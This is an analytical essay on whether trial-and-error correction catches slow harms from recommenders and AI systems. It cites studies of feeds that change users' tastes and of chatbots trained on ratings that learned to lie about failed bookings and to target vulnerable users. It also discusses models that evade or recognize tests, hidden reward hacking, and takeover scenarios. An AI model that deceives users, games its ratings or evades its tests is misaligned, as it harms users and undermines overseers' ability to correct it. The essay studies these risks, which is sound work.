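In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli and colleagues (2025) asked Twitter users how each post made them feel about the two political sides. Posts chosen by the engagement-based algorithm tended to make people feel better about their own side and worse about the other, compared with posts from a chronological feed. The researchers note that the 2020 experiment on Facebook could not show whether algorithms had also changed what people write.

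Users can affect each other's feeds even if nobody writes anything new. For *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2026), D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues built a small news site that ranked articles by popularity points. A click gave an article 1 point, and a "highlight", similar to a like, could add up to 100 more. Articles with more points moved up the list for later visitors.

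Suppose 100 moderates click on a moderate article and 5% of them highlight it, while 20 people with extreme views click on an extreme article and 30% highlight it. If only clicks count, the moderate article leads by 100 to 20. If each highlight adds 100 points, the moderate article has 100 + 500 = 600 points and the extreme one has 20 + 600 = 620. The next moderate visitor then sees the extreme article first, although five times as many people clicked on the moderate one.

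In an experiment with hundreds of people, D'Ignazi and colleagues compared a plain ranking with one that rewarded highlights and gave the left, centre and right separate lists. The second ranking led people to choose more extreme and polarized news. The researchers measured what people read, but not whether it changed their opinions.

*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues more generally that randomized trials suit outcomes that people experience independently, and are a poor way to study outcomes such as the polarization of a whole society. The paper fairly describes what trials leave out, but gives no evidence that the missing effects are large. Those effects could also go in the opposite direction. Stray and colleagues expect their rankings to work better if a platform adopted them for everyone, because publishers would have a reason to write more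 constructive posts. Publishers might instead learn to imitate the signs of constructiveness that raise a post's ranking, as they once learned to write headlines that attracted clicks.

Short experiments also leave open whether small effects accumulate. A feed could add 0.01 SD of polarization every three months, too little for any of these studies to detect. If none of it faded, the total after ten years would be 0.4 SD, more than a third of the rise of about 1.1 SD in the United States between 1978 and 2020. If half of the existing effect faded every three months, the total would never exceed 0.02 SD, and the experiments are consistent with either case.

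### What can be attributed to the algorithms

The experiments are evidence that seeing more hostile political posts makes people feel colder toward the other party, at least for a short time, and that X's 2023 algorithm changed some users' views on policy. They do not show that feeds caused a large part of the national rise in polarization. The success of Stray's rankings does not show this either, because a better feed might reduce hostility that people picked up from television.

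When researchers switch an algorithm off and find no effect, the result is harder to interpret. Suppose an algorithm moves someone's views by 0.12 SD, 0.10 through the accounts it leads them to follow and 0.02 through the way it orders each day's posts. Switching it on for a new user would eventually produce the full 0.12, but switching it off for a long-time user would remove only the 0.02. That change is too small for most studies to detect, so the result would look almost the same as if the algorithm had never influenced anyone.

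A better test would randomly assign people to a feed on the day they join and follow them for years. Nyhan and colleagues also call for longer experiments and experiments on new users. A platform could easily run such a test with a holdout, but outsiders would find it very difficult. They would also need to know when the platform changed its ranking, and Bagchi and colleagues note that the dates and exact effects of most of the 63 emergency changes are still not public.

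Lasting effects also make repair harder. When OpenAI withdrew its flattering model, the added flattery stopped within days. If Gauthier and colleagues are right, users of a platform that returns to an older feed will still follow the accounts they added under the newer one, and may keep the opinions they formed. The platform would have to address those effects separately, and an experiment that only switched the algorithm off would suggest there were none.

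## Recommenders that may change what people want

X's algorithm changed some users' political opinions in 2023, but nothing suggests that anyone had trained it to do so. Stuart Russell has made a stronger claim about recommenders, the systems that choose which posts, videos or products to show people. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he argued that the way to get more clicks is "to change the user's preferences" so that they become easier to predict, rather than to find what people like. He wrote that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so making people more extreme would help a feed maximize clicks.

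Preference drift is a change that a system causes in what its users want. One reader of the book accepted that an advanced system could cause it deliberately, but objected that nobody had shown this happening. Changing a person is difficult, and a feed might gain far more by matching posts to the tastes people already have. A feed can also lead someone to a new video channel, and then to that channel's next videos, without changing the person's tastes.

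The objection was fair, because Russell had described a mechanism without measuring its effect. Three years later, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell, wrote in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) that the extent of such influence in practice "has yet to be measured".

### How a system could gain by changing tastes

Suppose showing a user familiar content earns an average of 0.5 clicks per period. Showing new content earns 0.3 for the first three periods and 0.9 after that, because the user's taste has shifted.

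| Periods counted | Clicks from familiar content | Clicks from new content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 7.2 |

A system gets more total clicks over four periods by showing familiar content, but over five periods it gets more by shifting the user's taste. A system that plans only one step ahead compares 0.5 clicks for familiar content with 0.3 for content that shifts taste, so it chooses the familiar content.

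Many reinforcement learning systems have no fixed cut-off and instead use a discount factor δ, as the pricing programs did, so that later clicks count for less. Over an endless future, familiar content is then worth 0.5 ÷ (1 − δ) and new content (0.3 + 0.6δ³) ÷ (1 − δ). New content is worth more when δ is above about 0.69, so even a system that discounts the future quite heavily can gain from the shift. But this depends on tastes changing within a few periods. If a period is one video and tastes take months to change, the extra clicks come so late that they count for almost nothing.

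Clicks would fall by 40% at first and then settle 80% above their old level, so the operator's dashboard would eventually show an improvement. After a short A/B test, the operator would reject the new content. A long holdout helps a company notice that users have learned to skip its ads, but in this case it would lead the operator to choose the version that changes people.

Russell's point about predictability works in a similar way. Suppose someone wants football news on half of all days and recipes on the other half, and a feed cannot tell which they want on a given day. Whichever it puts first, it gets a click half the time. If the person loses interest in recipes and wants football every day, the feed can put football first and get twice as many clicks, although the person is no more interested in reading than before.

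A system that plans one step ahead can still shift tastes by accident. Suppose a user clicks on 51% of football posts and 50% of recipes, and each post shown raises interest in its topic by one percentage point. The system always shows football, and after 20 posts the gap has grown from 1 point to 21. Unlike a system that plans far enough ahead, this one gains nothing from looking for ways to influence the user.

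### Reinforcement learning at YouTube and Facebook

Two large companies were already using reinforcement learning on their users when Russell's book came out. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a model that helped choose videos on YouTube. The model updated its description of a user's interests after each event. Its reward was based on activities such as clicking and watching over the next 4 to 10 hours, which is long enough to cover an evening of viewing but too short for most changes of taste. It was one of many models that nominated videos, and a separate ranking model decided which of those videos people saw.

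The researchers mainly measured viewing time. It rose by 0.85% when they corrected the training so that the model chose a good set of videos and not just the single best one. Both groups in that test had a model with the same reward, so the gain does not show what planning hours ahead contributed. In another live experiment at YouTube, people engaged more with far-sighted recommendations than with short-sighted ones. A different correction by Chen and colleagues left viewing time unchanged but raised the number of videos viewed by 0.53%. They took this as a sign of greater enjoyment, but it could also mean that people gave up on more videos. Chen and colleagues did not report whether anyone's tastes had changed.

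*Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018) describes how Facebook used reinforcement learning to decide whether to send a notification. Facebook had previously used supervised models to predict whether a notification would lead to a click or a "meaningful interaction". The new system used Q-learning with a neural network to choose between sending and dropping each notification. It received a reward for the person's later activity on Facebook and a penalty for each notification it sent. Facebook retrained it every day on data from people who had received its notifications. A similar system for people who manage Facebook pages learned from several weeks of data, which is long enough for a habit to form.

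The engineers also built a tool to check whether a problem suited reinforcement learning. It looks for a feature of the user's situation that responds to the system's actions and also predicts reward. If there is none, a simpler method will do. Facebook was therefore looking for problems where the system could affect later reward by changing a user's situation. The feature might be harmless, such as how recently the person opened the app, but Gauci and colleagues do not list the features Facebook used. They report "significant" improvements in activity and meaningful interactions, but no measure of whether people valued Facebook more or had simply become used to checking it.

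### How far ahead today's systems plan

Most large recommenders still optimize only for the next reaction. *RecoMind* (Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Pinterest, reports that such systems commonly use supervised learning and that reinforcement learning at this scale "remains scarce". Its system optimizes over a single session, which ends when the user leaves. In a live test on a video platform, it raised the number of videos people watched for more than 10 seconds by 15.81%. It was trained on simulated users whose general interests stayed fixed throughout a session, so it could learn that one video leads well to another but not that a month of videos changes a person.

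Without using reinforcement learning, Pinterest has also tried to bring people back over longer periods by prioritizing items that it predicts they will save and revisit. According to *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), no known reinforcement learning system had explicitly pursued such return visits at Pinterest's scale while also solving the practical problems involved.

The Chinese video company Kuaishou relies on reinforcement learning more heavily. Its *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a recommender that handled about a quarter of all requests in its two main apps and raised the time people spent in them by 0.54% and 1.24%. But in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval*, Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) point out that this training teaches the recommender to make choices that a second model scores highly, rather than to optimize for long-term reward. Their own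 music recommender does optimize for later rewards within a listening session. It uses a discount factor of 0.9, so a like 20 songs later counts for 12% as much as an immediate one, and a like 50 songs later for about 0.5%. They tested it only on recorded data.

Another Kuaishou system is closer to the kind Russell worried about. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes training a recommender on the long-term value of the relationship between a viewer and a video maker. Kuaishou tested the system on more than 20 million users of its live-streaming feed from July to October 2024, and revenue rose by 38.64%. On the short-video feed, watch time rose by only 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%. This training rewards the system for turning occasional viewers into devoted, paying ones. But the system may also have become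 better at finding viewers who were already willing to pay, and the revenue figure can't separate the two effects.

### Incentives that a change in training can reveal

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* that keeping a system short-sighted can fail as a safeguard even if nobody changes the system's objective. They call an incentive "hidden" when some behaviour would improve a system's results but the system does not learn that behaviour.

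In one of their tests, a program repeatedly chooses between two actions. The selfish action gives half a point more now but one point less in the next round. Always choosing it gives −0.5 points per round, and never choosing it gives 0. The researchers set the program to count only the current round, so it should choose the selfish action, and ordinary programs almost always did.

They then trained many programs side by side, and at regular intervals replaced the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. Now the programs often learned to give up the half-point. Programs that had given it up in one round scored better in the next, so the selection process copied them, even though none of them planned ahead. Even without this selection, a simple Q-learning program failed the test in three of five runs. It usually repeated its previous action, so it gave its current action credit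 for the effects of the one before.

Krueger and colleagues also built a small simulated news recommender. Adding the selection process made the recommender more accurate, but also made readers' interests change faster and further. Readers who disliked the top article became less likely to return, and after a few hundred steps usually only one type of reader was left. Such departures matter in studies of real feeds because they can change the average tastes on a platform even if nobody's own tastes have changed.

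The simulation assumed that seeing an article always increases interest in its topic, so it is not evidence that real readers' interests drift. It does show that changing the training method can increase drift even when the objective stays the same. Companies may do something similar by hand. If engineers test many versions of a recommender and keep those with the best retention after several months, they favour versions that change people in profitable ways, even if each version plans only one step ahead. Nobody has tested whether this comparison holds, and engineers choose among far fewer versions than an automated process can.

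The researchers tried to fix this by repeatedly moving programs between copies of the simulation, so that any sacrifice one program made would benefit another. This largely worked in the simple tests but not in the news recommender.

### A penalty for changing people

Carroll and colleagues proposed that companies predict how a new recommender would change people before releasing it. They simulated users choosing from lists of items over ten steps, then trained a model on the lists and choices to estimate how the users' tastes would develop under a different recommender.

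They then compared the predicted changes with "safe shifts", which are changes the designers trust. One version counts only no change at all as safe. The other uses the way tastes would develop if the recommender chose items at random, which they call "natural". The penalized system was rewarded equally for content that suited users' current, original and "natural" tastes.

| Recommender | Score by current tastes | Score by original tastes | Score by "natural" tastes |
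|---|---|---|---|
| Plans one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Reinforcement learning with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning produced the most engagement, but the content it recommended would have had no value to the same users before the system changed what they wanted. The short-sighted system changed what users wanted in the same direction, but by less. The penalty prevented most of this change and reduced engagement by about 30%. A company would probably notice that loss before it noticed any benefit.

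The researchers designed the simulation so that reinforcement learning would manipulate users, so these numbers don't measure how large the problem is in reality. They made people with certain tastes choose less randomly, which made those people easier to satisfy. The method also tended to underestimate the harm. For one unpenalized system, the three scores added up to 3.36 by the users' true tastes but 7.17 by the model's estimate. By that estimate, that system still scored well below the penalized one, so a company would have received a warning, but one that understated the harm.

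The main weakness is the idea of a safe shift. Using people's original tastes as the standard penalizes the changes that come with growing up. If an earlier feed had already shaped those tastes, the standard would also preserve that feed's influence. Random recommendations are not a neutral standard either. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) reports an experiment in which a social media platform replaced some users' learned preferences with random numbers. The posts those users saw were less popular than the posts other users saw. There is no obvious reason to prefer the person a random feed would produce. Carroll and colleagues accept that their standards are crude and would flag many harmless changes.

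### Changes that people welcome

People often want their tastes to change. A listener who discovers jazz through a music service may be grateful for it, and a recommender that avoided every such change would be dull. Krueger and colleagues also say that such changes can be desirable and that designers should not try to prevent those that come from good arguments or evidence.

Some apparent changes in what people want may be discoveries of what they already liked. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) presents a mathematical model of people who are unsure what they like and learn by consuming things. In the model, they learn most when they try one good at a time. If two goods always come together, they cannot tell which one they enjoyed, and a mistaken belief can last. A recommender could therefore help people find out what they like or keep them from finding out.

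This is a good reply to the claim that all drift is harmful, but it does not justify relying on clicks. In the worked example, new content ends up earning 0.9 clicks whether it is jazz or gambling videos. Asking people afterwards whether they are happy with the change helps only partly, because they already have the new taste when they answer. It would be better to ask them beforehand as well, and to ask whether they approve of how the change came about. Someone might welcome a taste that came from trying new things but object to one that developed because the feed hid the alternatives.

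### Chatbots that learned to manipulate for ratings

Experiments with chatbots give better evidence that a model can learn ways to influence people through training, although the people were simulated. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took a safety-trained version of Meta's Llama 3 and trained it further, in repeated rounds, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models that played the users.

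Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The chatbot learned to encourage drug use when a simulated user wanted that support and would reward it. It also learned to claim that a booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed, because users gave it bad ratings for mentioning the error.

One scenario closely resembles Russell's mechanism. Users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and then acted on the chatbot's advice. Those who went ahead had a good experience and gave higher ratings later in the conversation, so the chatbot learned to get more users to go ahead by leaving out the drawbacks. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this set-up is unrealistic.

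They also tested a chatbot on a group in which only 2% of users would reward harmful advice. It learned to recognize those users from descriptions of their character and give them harmful advice, while giving suitable advice to almost everyone else. In a service with a million users, the same fault would put 20,000 people at risk while average ratings looked good. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity could not distinguish this chatbot from the original one.

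The attempted repairs did not work well. Safety examples improved the test scores but otherwise made little difference, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Filtering harmful conversations out of the training data stopped the booking chatbot from lying, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect.

Most of these conversations lasted only one or two turns, so manipulation did not require planning far ahead. When the researchers extended the planning to as many as ten steps, harmful behaviour did not increase much, which they attributed to unstable training. The April 2025 ChatGPT update that flattered users suggests that rewarding a model for thumbs-up ratings can also cause problems with real users. But it flattered large numbers of people openly, so it is not evidence that a deployed chatbot has learned to single out vulnerable users.

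### A sleep campaign that kept people awake

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a field experiment on a short-video platform that wanted to reduce late-night use. The platform made videos in which celebrities told viewers to get some rest, and ranked them higher between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen group of users. During the campaign week, that group's late-night use rose by 14.75% and its total use by 2.18%. Use stayed higher for several weeks after the campaign ended.

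The researchers argue that the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content for them to discover that they liked it. When the campaign supplied that content, users responded, and the recommender kept showing them more. If so, the campaign changed what the recommender had learned about users, not what they wanted. Records of what users saw and how they responded support this explanation, but the records could look much the same if the videos had created the taste.

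In either case, the attempted fix made the problem worse, and the platform could tell because it had a comparison group. If it had looked only at total use, the campaign would have seemed to work.

### Theory, simulation and observation

The theory behind Russell's claim is sound. If a system counts rewards far enough ahead, and people would produce more reward with different tastes, then it can gain reward by changing their tastes. Simulations show that learning systems can find and use this incentive, but the simulations' designers had to decide how easily users' tastes would change. Using language models as the simulated users does not solve this problem. In *SimUSER* (2025), 50 such users saw only action and horror films and came to rate those genres more highly, but nobody knows how closely real viewers would match them.

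Nobody appears to have shown that a deployed recommender changed people's tastes because its training rewarded the change, so Russell's statement that feeds were already doing this in 2019 still goes beyond the evidence. The evidence does support parts of the claim. Companies use reinforcement learning on their users, and at least one has trained a system on the long-term value of relationships. The X experiment shows that a feed can change opinions.

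A large platform could test much of it. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes an experiment in which Netflix divided users into eight groups of about a million each and promoted a different category of programme to each group for five weeks. After such an experiment, a platform could give everyone the same recommendations again, as Google did in its studies of ads, and see whether people still chose the category promoted to them. With groups of that size, it could detect a difference of 0.004 standard deviations. To find out whether planning ahead matters, the platform could compare two recommenders that differ only in how far ahead they count rewards, and both record what people click and ask them what they would like to watch.

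Kuaishou can detect a 0.021% change in weekly retention, but none of these companies has published a comparable measure of how its recommender changes people's tastes. If the recommenders are changing tastes, iterative correction is failing at the first step, noticing the problem, because the change would look like success in the available figures.

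## What a record of past failures can prove

People usually judge iterative correction by the failures they know about, which are a biased sample. Suppose deployed optimizers have had 50 fast failures and 50 slow ones, and people notice 90% of the fast ones and 10% of the slow ones. The record then contains 45 fast failures and 5 slow ones, so 90% of the known failures are fast even though only half of all failures were.

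The success rate of repairs is biased in the same way. If engineers fix 40 of the 45 known fast failures and 2 of the 5 known slow ones, they have fixed 84% of the known failures but only 42% of all 100, because nobody tried to repair the 50 that went unnoticed.

Correcting for this bias would require knowing what share of slow failures people notice, and that share is unknown. Five known slow failures would mean 10 in total if people notice half of them, and 500 if they notice one in a hundred.

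The record would be misleading even if people eventually noticed every failure. Suppose that one fast and one slow failure began each year from 2011 to 2025, and that people notice the fast ones after one year and the slow ones after twelve. By the end of 2026, they know about all 15 fast failures but only the four slow ones that began by 2014. The known failures took an average of 3.3 years to notice, about half the true average of 6.5. This matters most for new products. ChatGPT is four years old, so the record can't yet include any harm that it takes ten years to cause.

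Slow failures have often come to light through unusual sources of data. For example, German petrol stations have to disclose their prices, and Frances Haugen copied Facebook's documents. In a country without that disclosure rule, the same rise in petrol margins might have left no public record. A fairer sample would start with systems chosen at random, whether or not anyone had complained about them, and test each one with a long holdout.

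### Harms blamed on algorithms without proof

A list of slow harms can also include false ones. Polarization, loneliness and rents all have many causes, so people can easily blame an algorithm for a trend it did not start. Suppose researchers investigate 100 suspected harms, of which 10 are real. If their studies detect 80% of the real harms and wrongly report 5% of the others, they will announce 8 real harms and 4 or 5 false ones. More than a third of the announced harms would be false, and readers might never hear about the studies that found nothing.

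Evidence supports a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. If finding harm and finding none would both count in favour of a claim, neither result can support it. This is a problem for some critics, who treat a failure to find harm as a sign that the harm is well hidden.

A result of "no harm found" can mean a lot or very little, depending on how likely the study was to detect harm. Suppose someone thinks a feed is as likely to be harmful as harmless. A long, large experiment would detect the harm 80% of the time if it existed, and would give a false alarm 5% of the time if it did not. If this experiment finds nothing, the person should lower their estimate of the chance of harm from 50% to about 17%. If a short test with only a 10% chance of detecting the harm finds nothing, they should lower it only to 49%. A company that cites a two-week test as proof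 of safety is therefore claiming too much, as is a critic who dismisses a good long experiment.

### Wentworth's argument

John Wentworth's 2022 essay *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* is about advanced AI, not feeds or pricing programs. He reasons that if people can see an AI's problems and keep fixing them, humanity will probably survive. If AI does cause a catastrophe, then, correction will probably have failed, so researchers who want to prevent one should concentrate on how correction can fail. This argument is about what to work on and does not show that correction is likely to fail, so a long record of successful repairs does not contradict it.

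Wentworth worries about problems that nobody thinks to look for, as well as those that training has hidden. In one example, someone asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator for the home. The generator works perfectly and people everywhere build it, but nobody has asked whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb. Ordinary testing would not prompt anyone to ask, because the generator does what its users want.

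An AI could suggest the right questions, but people might not be able to judge its advice. Wentworth imagines a medieval lord watching an enemy make gunpowder. One adviser warns that the powder will explode, and another says the process is a magic ritual for seeing distant places. The lord knows too little to tell who is right. Consulting experts has the same problem, because a person needs some knowledge of a field to recognize a good expert in it.

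Wentworth considers the objection that companies and governments have always hidden problems and humanity has survived. He answers that wiping out humanity was hard with 20th-century technology. A commenter suggested instead that organizations that hide too many problems lose customers or elections and collapse before the damage spreads. This safeguard is real, but it works only when a hidden problem eventually hurts the organization that hides it. If the renters' allegations against RealPage are true, the landlords who used its software profited from the harm.

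### Leaded petrol

Wentworth's historical example is leaded petrol, which over decades damaged people's intelligence and made them more aggressive. Only its use by the public was a long and large enough test to reveal this. He uses the example to suggest that a society could slowly lose some of its ability to deal with other dangers, although he does not consider any particular version of that story very likely.

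Leaded petrol is an imperfect example for Wentworth's argument because people knew about the danger early. American companies began selling it in 1923, when doctors already knew that lead was poisonous. Within two years, several workers who made the additive had died, and public health scientists were warning about exhaust fumes. The United States began to phase it out only in the 1970s, and the last country to sell it for cars, Algeria, stopped in 2021. One commenter on Wentworth's essay similarly argued that the inventors knew about the danger but wanted the profits.

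Measuring the full harm of leaded petrol did take decades, as Wentworth says, but people suspected it from the beginning, and much of the delay came from the decision to keep selling. That makes leaded petrol more like Facebook's angry reaction than a harm nobody could have foreseen. The case also partly supports the optimists, because governments did eventually remove the lead, though too late for people who had grown up breathing it.

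### Christiano's account of drifting proxies

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training chatbots on people's ratings, described another gradual failure in 2019, in an account that *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* quotes at length. He contrasts persuading Bob to vote for Alice with helping Bob work out whether he should. A campaign can learn to persuade Bob by trial and error because it can count votes, but it can't learn to help him that way because no quick measurement shows whether Alice's victory would lead to the society he wants.

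Christiano expects AI to make people much better at reaching goals that are easy to measure, so that proxies which once worked reasonably well stop serving their purpose. A police force judged by complaints and by how safe people feel could at first improve its ratings by preventing crime. Later it could improve them further by suppressing complaints and hiding its failures. Companies judged by profit could move from serving customers to manipulating them. Once correcting these proxies became too complicated for people, the process of correction would itself have to rely on proxies. There might never be a moment when everyone agreed that something had gone wrong.

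He also warned that people who are good at stopping small failures may never receive a medium-sized warning before a very large failure. A good record of repairs therefore cannot refute his theory, but other evidence could. If the theory is right, official measures should increasingly diverge from independent ones. Researchers could test this by comparing police crime records with surveys that ask people whether they have been victims, and checking whether the gap grows where police forces use more AI.

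Some replies to Christiano were more hopeful. One commenter imagined an AI that reduces reported crime by making the report form longer. People would soon notice and fix this, and they would have to fix many such tricks before the system found one they could not detect. This is reassuring about the near future, although the fixes leave in place the tricks that people cannot see. Another commenter expected people to use partly reliable AI to build more reliable AI, and to undo problems such as feeds that maximize clicks. Christiano wrote in the same discussion that people would more likely than not avoid catastrophe.

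### How many attempts there will be

A commenter on Wentworth's essay thought the main danger was an irreversible disaster that arrives before people have made enough attempts. Trial and error may solve a problem too late. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, the chance of succeeding at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, which is 49% after three attempts and 89% after ten. These figures assume that the problem stays the same, but it may change as AI improves, making lessons from early attempts less useful. Bengio's concern about shrinking time to react is also a concern about having fewer attempts.

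Another commenter held that correction can work to a greater or lesser degree, in which case a little more research on current training methods might be just enough to prevent a disaster. Wentworth replied that companies already fix the problems their customers notice, without help from safety researchers. He thought it would be a strange coincidence if that ordinary effort fell just short and the extra research made up the difference. Neither had data on this.

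*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025) puts rough numbers on the question. It imagines an AI of about human ability that mostly accepts correction, and very careful developers who try to make it accept correction fully. It gives a sudden jump in ability a 25% chance of ruining the plan, deception a 50% chance, and confusion about the goal a 70% chance. If these dangers are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is

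0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 11%.

If the dangers tend to strike together, the chance could be as high as 30%. These are one person's guesses, and the post agrees with Wentworth that the plan would probably fail but disagrees with him about whether failure is certain. Wentworth answered that training can reward a model for seeming to search its own thoughts for problems, but cannot directly reward it for actually doing it. He added that other fields have made progress on similar problems mainly where enough customers could recognize a bad product, and that fields without such feedback tend to stagnate or fake their results.

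### OpenAI's iterative deployment

OpenAI makes a case for trial and error in *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company sees AI progress as a continuous series of systems, and thinks the best way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. It once expected a sudden leap from toy systems to world-changing ones, which is why it initially withheld GPT-2. OpenAI admits that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for future ones.

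OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case that the company considers a success. OpenAI gave some staff access to a model that can work alone for very long periods, and the model took unwanted actions that earlier tests had not revealed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from these failures, trained the model further, and added a monitor that examines whole sequences of actions instead of single steps. When OpenAI recreated some of the situations where the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the first several weeks.

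This is good evidence that a company can notice a failure and respond before the public has access to the model. But these failures showed up in logs within hours or days, and OpenAI tested its safeguards largely on situations it already knew about. The example provides little evidence about slow effects on users, since only a limited number of people inside the company used the model.

### Anthropic's bumpers

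Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) compares safety checks to the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. Developers train a model and examine it with many different methods. If they find signs of misalignment, meaning the model pursues goals its developers did not intend, they look for the cause, return to an earlier stage of training and try again. They keep monitoring the model after release. The plan requires developers to catch a misaligned model in time, but they don't need a full theory of why models become misaligned.

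The argument rests partly on the claim that "we have not yet failed badly at alignment." The essay also reports almost no naturally occurring cases that thorough testing would clearly have missed. Like any list of known failures, this evidence is biased, because misalignment that every test misses would not appear among the known cases.

Anthropic openly discusses another weakness: repeating the same tests can select for a model that evades them. Suppose an aligned model always passes and a misaligned one has a 1% chance of passing. If half of all training attempts produce an aligned model, developers will need about two attempts on average, and the model that passes will have about a 1% chance of being misaligned. If only one attempt in a hundred produces an aligned model, they will need about 50, and the model that passes will be about as likely to be misaligned as aligned, even though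 the tests are just as accurate. Developers who succeed only after many failures should therefore trust the result less, as the essay recommends. Training may also make the tests less accurate, as in the run that Google reported in October 2026, where a penalty accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning made its reward hacking harder to see.

Anthropic's answer is to use about half a dozen different kinds of test. If six independent tests each miss 20% of misaligned models, only about one misaligned model in 16,000 will pass all of them. But the tests may not be independent, because a misaligned model that can tell when someone is testing it might use that to pass all six. The essay limits its claims to systems of roughly human ability, and says its main assumptions will probably start to fail for systems that reason much better than people.

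### AI as a normal technology

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and expect its effects to spread over decades, because companies and institutions change slowly. They also argue that a system would have to prove reliable in minor tasks before anyone trusted it with important ones, so crude failures would show up early.

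If they are right about the pace, people will have many more chances to correct failures. ChatGPT's growth to 500 million weekly users in less than two and a half years seems to be weak evidence against them, because asking a chatbot for a recipe is very different from giving it control of a hospital. Their argument about early trials works best for systems that misunderstand instructions. It is weaker for harms that take years to appear, because a system can do well in every early trial and still cause them.

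### The warnings of 2026

In November 2026 Christiano gave three public lectures in Toronto. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes him as seeing a high risk of an "AI takeover" within three years, in which AI systems make the important decisions and people cannot stop them. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He was more optimistic in 2019, but was not then estimating the risk over three years. These are one expert's judgements, and no record of past failures can confirm or refute them, because no such takeover has happened before.

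His reasons bear more directly on whether failures can be fixed. Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton, who hosts the lectures, argue that training teaches AI systems to get high scores instead of helping people, and that the systems are learning to exploit the scoring (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). Christiano raised the same worry about measurable goals in 2019. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports that Christiano also said models can tell when they are being tested and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the tester wants.

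In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026), Christiano expected better scoring and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models. But he doubted that risk assessment and governance were mature enough for people to notice when things start to go wrong. He also thought no single current approach had a better than even chance of keeping superintelligence under control.

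Some people who build these systems have become more cautious too. In a September essay, OpenAI's chief scientist called for stronger safeguards and international coordination (Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*). According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's summary, Pachocki argued that nobody is prepared for AI that improves itself, and that OpenAI will hold back its models if necessary but cannot solve the problem alone (Mowshowitz (2026), in *An Alien Mind*). An earlier post on the same blog, *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, called the company's account of iterative deployment mostly very good but strongly disagreed with several of its key assumptions.

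### What would have to stay true

Optimists who rely on the past record must assume that the next systems will resemble the current ones. OpenAI makes this assumption explicitly, but its experience with the long-running model only partly supports it. The company's existing tests missed new kinds of failure in the next type of model, though it could use what it learned to build better tests. Progress may also shorten the time between generations. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reports OpenAI's claim that its agents now do three days' work for every day of work by its human researchers.

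Tests also have to keep measuring how systems behave in ordinary use. Facebook's ranking formula had no way to behave better during an A/B test than outside one, so a well-designed experiment gave an accurate result. If Christiano is right that current models adjust to their testers, even large experiments on them could give the wrong result. Wentworth's point about customers also matters here, because users who could see that ChatGPT was flattering them may not be able to judge an AI's work on a subject they do not understand.

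People can fix a failure only if they can still intervene after it happens. OpenAI could restore an older version of GPT-4o within a day, and an exchange could pause trading for five seconds. In the takeover Christiano describes, people would no longer have that option. Even in his slower scenario, from 2019, many AI systems pursuing simple goals would eventually resist large attempts at repair.

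Finally, developers need enough time to use what they learn. Anthropic accepts that its plan may be slow and expensive, and that it can work only if competition and regulation leave developers that time. A company that finds a problem on its tenth attempt will be under pressure to release the model anyway if a rival is about to release its own.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes that developers should have to document why a large reinforcement learning run is safe before they continue it. The company would like these documents to become "safety cases", the structured arguments about risk used in the aviation and nuclear industries. It admits that they will be hard to make as rigorous for AI, because each new level of ability brings new complexity. Its guidelines also cover investigating misalignment incidents, so developers would still learn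 from failures, but they would have to argue that a run was safe before they knew how it would turn out.
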